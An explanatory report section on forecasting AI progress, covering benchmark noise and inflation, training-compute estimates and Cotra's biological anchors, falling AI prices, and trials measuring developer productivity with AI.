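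Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product. LMArena is right that the difference between the identical copies was within the noise, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the higher score. The intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's figure is lower because it assumes more votes, and so less noise.

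If the versions a developer tests differ in quality, part of the gain from picking the highest scorer lasts, because new votes remove the effect of luck but voters still favour the version they prefer. That version may not be better at anything else. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, which should remove most of the luck.

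The effect is small for long-run forecasts, because a lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of head-to-head votes. The effect matters much more for predicting which company will be ranked first next month.

### Tests built from what models fail

Some benchmarks instead make early models look worse than they were, so later gains look too large. CAIS advises designers to keep initial performance low by concentrating on the tasks that current systems do worst on and removing those they can already do. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions, excluded those that the leading models of its time could already answer.

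Suppose a test designer tries 1,000 questions on a model. The model has no chance on 400 of them and a 50% chance on each of the other 600. The designer keeps the 700 that the model fails, so the model's score on the new test is 0%. If the same model takes the test again, it will get about 150 of the 700 right, or 21%, without having improved. A different model of equal ability may do better still, because the designer chose the questions for the first model's weaknesses.

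Building a new test from the questions a model fails also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key and that a model solves 80% of the other 900. It fails 180 sound questions and all 100 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 10% in the original test to 36% in the new one. Scores on the new test exaggerate progress at first and then level off even if models are still improving.

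A forecaster can avoid much of this by basing the trend only on models that were not used to filter the questions. Rerunning the filtering models on the finished test removes the part due to luck, but they remain at a disadvantage because the questions are still concentrated in areas where they are weak.

### How well the defences work

Keeping a test private makes it harder for answers to leak into training data, but developers can still train on similar tasks or publish only their best result. If a company runs its model on its own servers, testers have to send the questions there, so the test isn't completely secret. Singh and colleagues point out that such companies can collect all the prompts that Chatbot Arena sends to their models. Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking its questions for mistakes.

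New questions prevent memorisation only if they differ from earlier ones. Chatbot Arena's visitors write prompts every day, but Singh and colleagues found that some duplicated or nearly duplicated prompts from earlier months. The mix of prompts also changes, so an unchanged model might score differently over time. For example, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% in less than two years.

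Outside testers can avoid selective set-ups. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model with the same harness instead of the one its developer prefers. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fix the faulty tasks that OpenAI later found in that benchmark.

A forecaster's most useful check is a second test that developers haven't optimised for. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's post introducing the four variants, suggests optimising for one proxy and estimating the true value with another whose errors are independent. The second test can show how inflated the first score is, though it doesn't prevent the inflation.

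For example, suppose that an old model, trained before a public test came out, scores 40% on it and 30% on a private test of the same skill. A new model released a year later scores 80% and 60%. In logits, the new model gained 1.79 on the public test but only 1.25 on the private one:

inflation = 1.79 − 1.25 = 0.54 logits

Without that inflation, the new model would have scored about 70% on the public test instead of 80%. This assumes that the two tests have the same slope and that scores on the private test are not inflated.

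A precise estimate needs many questions. With 500 in the public test and 200 in the private one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 1.04 logits, so the inflation could be anywhere from 1 to 21 percentage points. The method also misses any gains from training on that general type of task, because those raise both scores. To detect them, the second test should differ in form, for example by having people judge the work.

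The forecaster can then convert the inflation into time. If ability really grows by 1.25 logits a year, 0.54 logits is about five months of progress. If the inflation stays the same, forecasts of when models will reach a given ability should be about five months later. If it keeps growing, the measured trend also overstates how fast ability is growing.

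## What can training compute tell a forecaster?

Developers can raise a test score without improving the model, but they have little reason to use more computation in training than they need. Some of the best-known AI forecasts of the early 2020s used training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), as their main variable. Training compute has since become harder to observe and a poorer guide to what models can do.

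### Two ways to estimate it

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, anyone can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are pieces of text, often parts of words. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in all. For 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is

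6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count toward the estimate of training compute. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token gets the same estimate as a model that has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them, if both train on the same number of tokens.

The other method starts from the hardware:

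training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish the run above in about 35 days. An outsider who guessed 30% would estimate 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter too low. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing models whose compute differs by factors of thousands. Both methods can underestimate total compute by much more if they leave out experiments, failed runs and later rounds of training.

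### Why forecasters liked it

Compute is measured on a ratio scale, and companies have to plan for it years ahead. Epoch AI also argues that researchers proposed many of the successful deep-learning methods decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive.

Scaling laws made the case stronger. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate compute to a model's loss, its error in predicting text. A simple version is

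loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute removes. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and a hundred times as much removes about 21%. A developer can fit the curve to small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

But a model with a low loss isn't necessarily useful. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which have nothing to do with whether a model can, for example, reconcile accounts. Further training to follow instructions and use tools can make a model much more useful without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

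### Cotra's biological anchors

The leading forecast based on training compute was a 2020 draft by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. She asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

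Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough for general intelligence, and estimated that amount in six ways, which she called "anchors". Three of them assume a neural network that does about as much processing as the brain. These three differ in their "effective horizon", which is how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. This is different from METR's time horizon. Longer effective horizons need more compute because the model must run longer for each piece of feedback.

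| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
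| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Cotra then estimated how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. According to Epoch AI's summary, this gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

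In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probabilities of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Much of the change came from lowering the bar for what AI would have to do, rather than from the compute trend. She now thought that automating AI research might be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation, and that is a lower bar than automating most remote work.

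### Where the forecast went wrong

Nobody can score Cotra's date yet, but her growth rates can be compared with what happened. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Using Epoch AI's data, Crox found that physical compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms had improved 3.0-fold, for a combined rate of about 10.7-fold. Cotra's forecast and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson had implied a combined rate of about 3.6-fold.

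The assumed growth rate makes a large difference when the gap in compute is large. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If growth never slowed, reaching the medium-horizon anchor from there would take about 21 years at 3.6-fold a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold. Davidson's version, which lets AI speed up its own development, originally had a median of 2043, but with Epoch AI's numbers the median is 2030.

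Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year instead of 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been far below 200% a year, so the choice of task contributed more to the error. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become easy, and that efficiency improves faster on tasks at the frontier.

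Some critics had noticed the weakness. Nostalgebraist, another blogger, pointed out that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, and that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that her forecast was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates.

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* rejects the whole approach and points out that Hans Moravec, in a 1988 book, projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that none had done so by early 2026. But he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, since researchers would look for a faster route if the existing one would take until the 2050s.

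An objection from David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, seems harder to answer. Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But algorithms improve 3.5 billion-fold over twenty years if they gain threefold each year, and about 190-fold even at Cotra's rate. A method that gives nearly the same answer for 2000 and 2020 is therefore a poor way to estimate how much compute the algorithms of 2020 required.

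Scaling laws added another uncertainty to estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI. Cotra's report assumed that the data needed to train a model grows with its parameter count to the power 0.8, as a commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* points out. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, so a model 1,000 times larger needs 1,000 times more data instead of 250 times. This raises Cotra's compute estimate if the parameter count is based on the brain. If the model instead has to reach a certain loss, the estimate falls, because Chinchilla's training method reaches that loss with less compute.

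### Effective compute and the dispute over algorithms

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If algorithms have become three times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵. Davidson uses this measure in his report for Open Philanthropy. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them.

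How soon developers cover that distance depends on how fast algorithms improve. An earlier study led by Anson Ho put the gain at about threefold a year in 2024. Ho and colleagues used the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2025 and got about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. In the same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. The table assumes that physical compute grows fivefold a year:

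| Algorithmic gain per year | Source of the estimate | Growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Ho and colleagues, low end | 5× | 5.7 |
| 3× | 2024 study | 15× | 3.4 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central | 30× | 2.7 |
| 16× | Catch-up, low end | 80× | 2.1 |
| 50× | Ho and colleagues, high end | 250× | 1.7 |
| 60× | Catch-up, high end | 300× | 1.6 |

The rates in the catch-up rows are probably too fast for a forecast of the frontier, because a developer that is catching up can copy known methods or train on a stronger model's answers, while the developer of the strongest model has nobody to copy. Ho and colleagues left out models trained on another model's output for a related reason: the training compute of such models doesn't include the compute behind that output.

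The wide range in Ho and colleagues' estimate comes from their method. They write

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in a family share the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Using only LLaMA 2, with a k of 0.20, gives a gain of 4. LLaMA 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives 20. Each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

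Algorithmic progress here means any improvement that training compute doesn't explain, so it includes better data and longer reasoning at the time of use. If developers use compute that outsiders don't count, algorithms appear to improve faster than they do.

### Why the metric has weakened

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Ho and colleagues put its capability at 2.65 on their raw scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. By their formula, achieving that gain through compute alone would have taken about 28 times more compute. A forecaster who had only the two compute estimates would have expected GPT-5 to be slightly worse.

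More of the improvement now comes after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, and treats this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pretraining than from reinforcement learning. The usual formula for training compute works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from, and outsiders rarely know how many tokens it generated. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens and then trains on them, that adds about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13% of the pretraining run in the earlier example.

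A model's score also depends on inference compute, which is the compute a trained model uses to do a task. The same model can score far higher with a larger reasoning budget, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, so no single capability score corresponds to its training compute.

Laboratories no longer publish the figures that forecasters might use to model how training compute affects progress. In Costa's audit, no closed system released in 2026 has an estimate of training compute. The seven systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon come from a narrow period, and a smooth line through them can't show whether compute, algorithms or reasoning effort drove the increase in time horizons. Costa also warns against treating the missing estimates as random, because whether a system has one depends on its developer and release date. The open-weight models all have estimates, but a relationship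 fitted to them may not hold for the closed models at the frontier.

### Power, chips and spending

Outsiders can still observe some inputs, and a data centre's power supply is among the hardest to hide. A site that draws one gigawatt can run 500,000 chips if each needs two kilowatts, including cooling. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, the site would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, roughly a sixth of Cotra's lifetime anchor. This is closer to a ceiling on training compute than an estimate of it, since the company may use most of the site to serve customers. A chart of power also understates growth in compute when newer chips are more efficient.

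Chip purchases are closer to compute itself, but they measure additions to a company's supply rather than the total. If a company buys 100,000 chips every year and keeps each for five years, its supply grows for the first five years even though its purchases stay flat. Cloud companies also rent out chips, so the buyer may not be the one training the model.

Capital spending is easy to follow in company accounts, but it is the measure least directly tied to any particular model. It includes land and buildings, and sometimes warehouses that have nothing to do with AI. If spending on AI hardware doubles in a year and each dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute, total new compute grows 2.7-fold. But if the share that goes to the largest training run falls from 20% to 10%, that run grows only 1.35-fold.

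These inputs are better for forecasting how much compute the industry will have than how capable its models will be. Alexander credits Cotra and Davidson with coming close on spending and the price of compute, but their forecasts still went wrong because of algorithms. Input trends can also break. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's widely cited 2018 analysis of training compute overestimated growth, and that the trend may already have been breaking when it was published.

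A slowdown in physical inputs could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for experiments. In a standard economic model of research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually falls in proportion to the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute, which is their product, grows 15-fold. If the exponential growth rate of compute then halves, compute grows about 2.2-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 6.7-fold a year if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, but only 3.9-fold if they slowed in proportion.

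## What can prices and running costs tell a forecaster?

AI companies have mostly stopped disclosing how much compute they use for training, but they still publish price lists. Prices are useful to forecasters because they have a true zero and can be compared with wages. However, people use "the price of AI" to mean four different quantities, which can move in opposite directions.

### Four quantities

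The price per token is what a developer charges for the text a model reads and writes, usually quoted per million tokens. The price of a fixed score is the least a buyer must pay to use a model that reaches a given benchmark score, such as 50%. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses to complete it. The cost of the best score is the cost of running the highest-scoring model, regardless of budget.

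Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 50,000 tokens to reconcile an account, so the job costs $0.50. Its successor costs $1 per million tokens but reasons at length and uses a million tokens for the same job. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the number of tokens has risen twentyfold, so the job now costs $1, twice as much as before.

The successor may still be the better buy. If the old model got the job right 25% of the time and the new one gets it right 80% of the time, the cost per correct result fell from $2 to $1.25. If someone also spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, that cost fell from $22 to $7.50, and tokens account for only a small part of it.

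Total spending can rise while all these prices fall. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The economist Torsten Slok calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a cheaper resource that they spend more on it overall.

### How fast prices are falling

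Estimates of the yearly fall in prices range from less than twofold to several hundredfold. Epoch AI produced some of the highest. It listed the models that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks, kept each one that was cheaper than all those released before it, and fitted an exponential trend to their token prices. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50-fold. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of that year's work.

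Some of the fastest trends are based on very little data. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond fell from $6.00 to $0.18 per million tokens in less than eight months. That is equivalent to a fall of well over 200-fold per year, but this annual rate is extrapolated from only four models.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell. They priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price, and concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition maths problems. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the 90% confidence interval includes no fall. Meanwhile, the cost of running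 the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a method that statistical agencies apply to computers, called a hedonic index:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects show how prices change at constant capability. By this measure, list prices per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

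| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier | Cheapest token price at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 50-fold (median) | 2 months |
| Epoch AI, later | Cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months |
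| Zhu | Average token price at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

The 13-fold figure comes from a report that Epoch AI publicised in September 2026. According to Zhu, it covers the cost of completing tasks when the buyer can choose among models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

### Why the estimates differ

Zhu's figure is the lowest partly because it covers the whole market, including models that few well-informed buyers would choose, while the other estimates follow the cheapest option. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest token price among fairly capable models fell just 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year when Zhu tracked it separately.

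The rate at which costs fall also depends heavily on the score chosen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. A forecaster interested in work that AI could already do cheaply in 2024 should therefore expect much smaller savings than the headline rates imply.

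Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's earlier one partly because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because of those extra tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the early years. That does not fit easily with Epoch AI's data, in which prices fell faster, by a median of 200-fold a year, when Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024. Prices may have fallen fastest in 2024 and early 2025 and more slowly since, but the methods differ too much to be sure.

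Zhu's index suggests that the fall is uneven. Two months in which new models entered the data, February and September 2025, account for half of it. From January to July 2026 there was no clear fall. Zhu says a rate fitted to such a short, uneven period can't support a forecast.

The price per completed task is even less certain. Zhu calculated it over three periods:

| Start of series (all end in July 2026) | Yearly change in log price per task | 95% interval |
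|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| March 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The estimate's sign changes with the period and the method, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu claimed in the first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, published in August, that the price per task had stopped falling, but withdrew the claim in the November revision.

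Any price at constant capability also depends on how capability is measured. Zhu found signs of possible contamination in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged (correlation 0.998), but the index also depends on the distances between models, and the central estimate fell from 40% a year to 29%. With another treatment of measurement error, the same removal lowered the estimate from 59% to 32%.

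### Plotting score against cost

A plot of score against cost per task, with a point for each model and setting, shows what each score cost, which a chart of record scores leaves out. The points that no other point beats on both measures form a frontier. Improvements in models move this frontier towards higher scores and lower costs, while a developer that only spends more moves along the existing frontier.

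Suppose that scores rise by 10 points a year at any fixed budget, and by 20 points for every hundredfold increase in spending:

| Budget per task | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| $100 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| $10,000 | 60% | 70% | 80% |

In a hypothetical example, the record score rises from 20% in year 1 to 50% in year 2, while the record-holder's spending rises from $1 to $100 per task. Better models account for 10 of the 30 points gained, and the extra spending accounts for the other 20. A forecaster who sees only the scores might predict 80% for year 3, but reaching that score would mean spending $10,000 per task.

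Budgets vary this much in practice. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per task to run OpenAI's o3 at its high setting on ARC-AGI. The harness also affects the cost, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so a forecaster needs to know both the harness and the budget.

Gundlach and colleagues separated the two kinds of progress by estimating the yearly gain in scores with and without holding cost constant. Among frontier models, the gain on GPQA Diamond was 1.30 logits a year, or 0.68 with cost held constant. A rise from 50% to 90% is 2.2 logits, which takes 1.7 years at the first rate and 3.2 years at the second. Adjusting for cost mattered less for competition maths (where it lowered the gain from 2.6 to 2.2) and SWE-bench Verified (from 1.1 to 0.89). It made no difference among the seven models that had set records on GPQA Diamond, so whether spending explains half the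 progress depends on which models are included.

### Can spending on inference keep rising?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much recent progress depends on spending more on inference, and that this spending can't keep growing indefinitely. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. He also thinks that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for the improvement it brings.

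Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's analysis but thinks he overstates the burden, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls rapidly. It adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

Part of the disagreement is about which of the four quantities matters. Ord's concern is mainly the cost of the best score, while Epoch AI's reply is about the price of a fixed one. A forecaster can connect the two by asking how long a new capability takes to become affordable:

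delay in years = ln(cost at launch / affordable cost) / ln(yearly fall)

If a task costs $1,000 when a model first manages it, and firms would pay $50, the cost takes 1.9 years to fall to $50 when prices fall fivefold a year, 1.2 years when they fall 13-fold, and almost six years at Zhu's rate.

If launch costs also rise, the delay grows. Suppose each year's record costs three times as much as the last, while the price of a fixed score falls fivefold a year. The delay then grows by ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.7 years, every year. Records set one year apart become affordable about 1.7 years apart, so affordable AI improves about 60% as fast as the record. Ord would then be right that the burden persists at the frontier, even though each capability soon becomes cheap.

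Evidence from time horizons supports Epoch AI's position. Redwood Research calculated an "affordable" time horizon, the longest task that a model is more likely than not to complete for less than a set fraction of the human cost. It found that progress was just as fast with this spending cap. The long tasks that models complete aren't especially expensive relative to human labour, though this is partly because models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks.

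How long inference spending can keep rising also depends on the supply of compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as the underlying compute. If the tokens needed for a frontier task grew tenfold in that year, the industry could run less than half as many of those tasks as a year earlier. This would slow widespread use but hardly affect benchmark records, which need only a few runs.

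### Combined cost as a measure of difficulty

Cost could also replace human time as the measure of a task's difficulty. The combined cost of a task is what it takes for people and AI to complete it together:

combined cost = hours of human work × hourly wage + spending on AI

For example, a job that takes four hours of human work at $80 an hour and $60 of AI use has a combined cost of $380. The combined cost is easier to measure than unaided human time, because testers can work with AI as they normally would. It also covers projects with several people, including their time on handovers and review.

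Combined cost reflects how much expertise a task needs. METR wants its time horizon to factor that out, David Rein of METR tells Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Filan points out that multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may take about equally long for people who know how. The second task would cost more, because fewer people can do it and their time is more expensive. This makes cost a better predictor only if such tasks are also harder for AI, but models have often acquired expert knowledge before they could handle long, simple errands.

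The main weakness of combined cost is that it falls as AI labour keeps getting cheaper, even if the job hasn't changed. If the same job takes two hours of human work and $15 of AI use a year later, its combined cost is $175, and its measured difficulty has fallen by more than half. Adjusting for AI prices wouldn't fully fix the problem, because people also hand more of the work to AI as it improves.

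One solution is to fix each set of tasks and its costs at a particular date, such as mid-2026, and build a new set later. Forecasters would then have to link the sets, as they do with successive benchmarks. It is also somewhat circular to predict AI's performance with a measure that already includes it. Combined cost therefore seems more useful alongside human time than as a replacement for it.

### What else affects prices

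Developers can also change prices for commercial reasons. When Google launched Gemini 4, Willison noted that two versions, Carbon and Argon, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and that these prices would double on 1 December 2026. Google said that Argon used fewer tokens per turn, so the two versions could cost different amounts per task despite having the same price per token.

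List prices can also differ from what customers pay. Large customers negotiate discounts that outsiders can't see, and buyers switch between models. In September, Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price US businesses paid had fallen from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. The share of usage going to frontier models also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% by September. If frontier models cost $1.20 per million tokens and others $0.20, that shift would lower the average from $0.73 to $0.65 without any price cuts.

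Margins and subsidies can make technical progress look faster than it is. Suppose a developer charges $6 for a service that costs it $4 to provide, and a year later charges $1 for the same service, which now costs it $2. The price has fallen sixfold, but the cost has only halved. The developer can't keep cutting its margin indefinitely, and at that cost it would have to at least double the price to stop selling at a loss.

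Any company with enough chips can host open-weight models, so competition should keep the margins on them small. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score on competition maths fell 4.7-fold a year for open-weight models and 11.7-fold for all models. The rates were much closer on GPQA Diamond, at 4.6-fold and 5.3-fold. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, but the open-weight rates are probably the safer guide to how much of the fall comes from better technology.

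## What do revenue, adoption and results at work show that tests do not?

Prices show what it costs to run a model, but not how much more people get done with it, which researchers call uplift. For a given task, uplift is the time people need without AI divided by the time they need with it, so an uplift of 2 means they finish in half the time.

### Timing developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known uplift trial between February and June 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers for 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their times by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut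 them by 20%.

The participants may have used the tools badly, although METR's Joel Becker went through many of the screen recordings and mostly saw reasonable prompting, sometimes better than his own, according to AI Engineer, a conference for software developers. He recalled that most participants had used language models before but far fewer knew Cursor. The trial's own records of their experience don't quite match his memory.

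A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group, as METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones. The estimates for the follow-up come from METR (2026):

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
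| Follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to claims that this proves AI now makes developers 18% more productive, because METR itself considers the data too compromised to show that. Both of the new intervals include zero effect. The bigger problem is that many developers refused to work without AI, so they either skipped the trial or withheld some of their tasks from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

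The original trial had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended projects, which AI might have helped with more, because these were hard to package for the study.

If AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and doesn't affect the other 60, it saves 20% of the total time. But if developers keep 30 of those 40 tasks out of a trial, the measured saving on the remaining 70 is only 7%. METR thinks AI probably did speed up open-source developers by late 2025, and that the gain could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from its data. It is redesigning the experiment. Timing tasks is also getting harder, because developers who run several agents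 work on several tasks at once.

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't need a control group. In May, METR (2026) published one that asked separately how much AI increased people's speed and how much it increased the value of their work. These can differ a lot. An analyst who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours is working 12 times as fast, but if the chart wasn't worth two hours of anyone's time, the gain in value is much smaller. METR considers surveys flawed but useful, and mainly worries that people answer complicated quantitative questions inaccurately. The developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

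OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. If six people with agents did as much as ten without them, agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But nobody had to make the trade, and people can feel unable to go back to working without a tool even if it raises their productivity only slightly. METR (2026) would ideally compare productivity in AI research with and without AI, but says that an experiment that estimates the effect accurately is very difficult to run.

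### From more code to more products

Output studies measure how much people produce rather than how long they take. He et al. (2026) reported that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone else usually reviews, were at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%.

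Much of the difference could come from the work that surrounds coding. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix whatever breaks. If coding used to take a share p of the time behind each release, and AI makes coding s times as fast, then

growth in releases = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

A 180% increase means s is 2.8. If p is 0.36, releases grow 1.3-fold, which matches the 30%. Doubling the speed of coding again would add only another 9%, and even instant coding couldn't raise releases above 1.56 times their original level. These numbers are only an illustration, since 180% is the top of the range and more activity doesn't always mean faster work. Developers may split the same change into more pull requests, or try more ideas and discard most of them.

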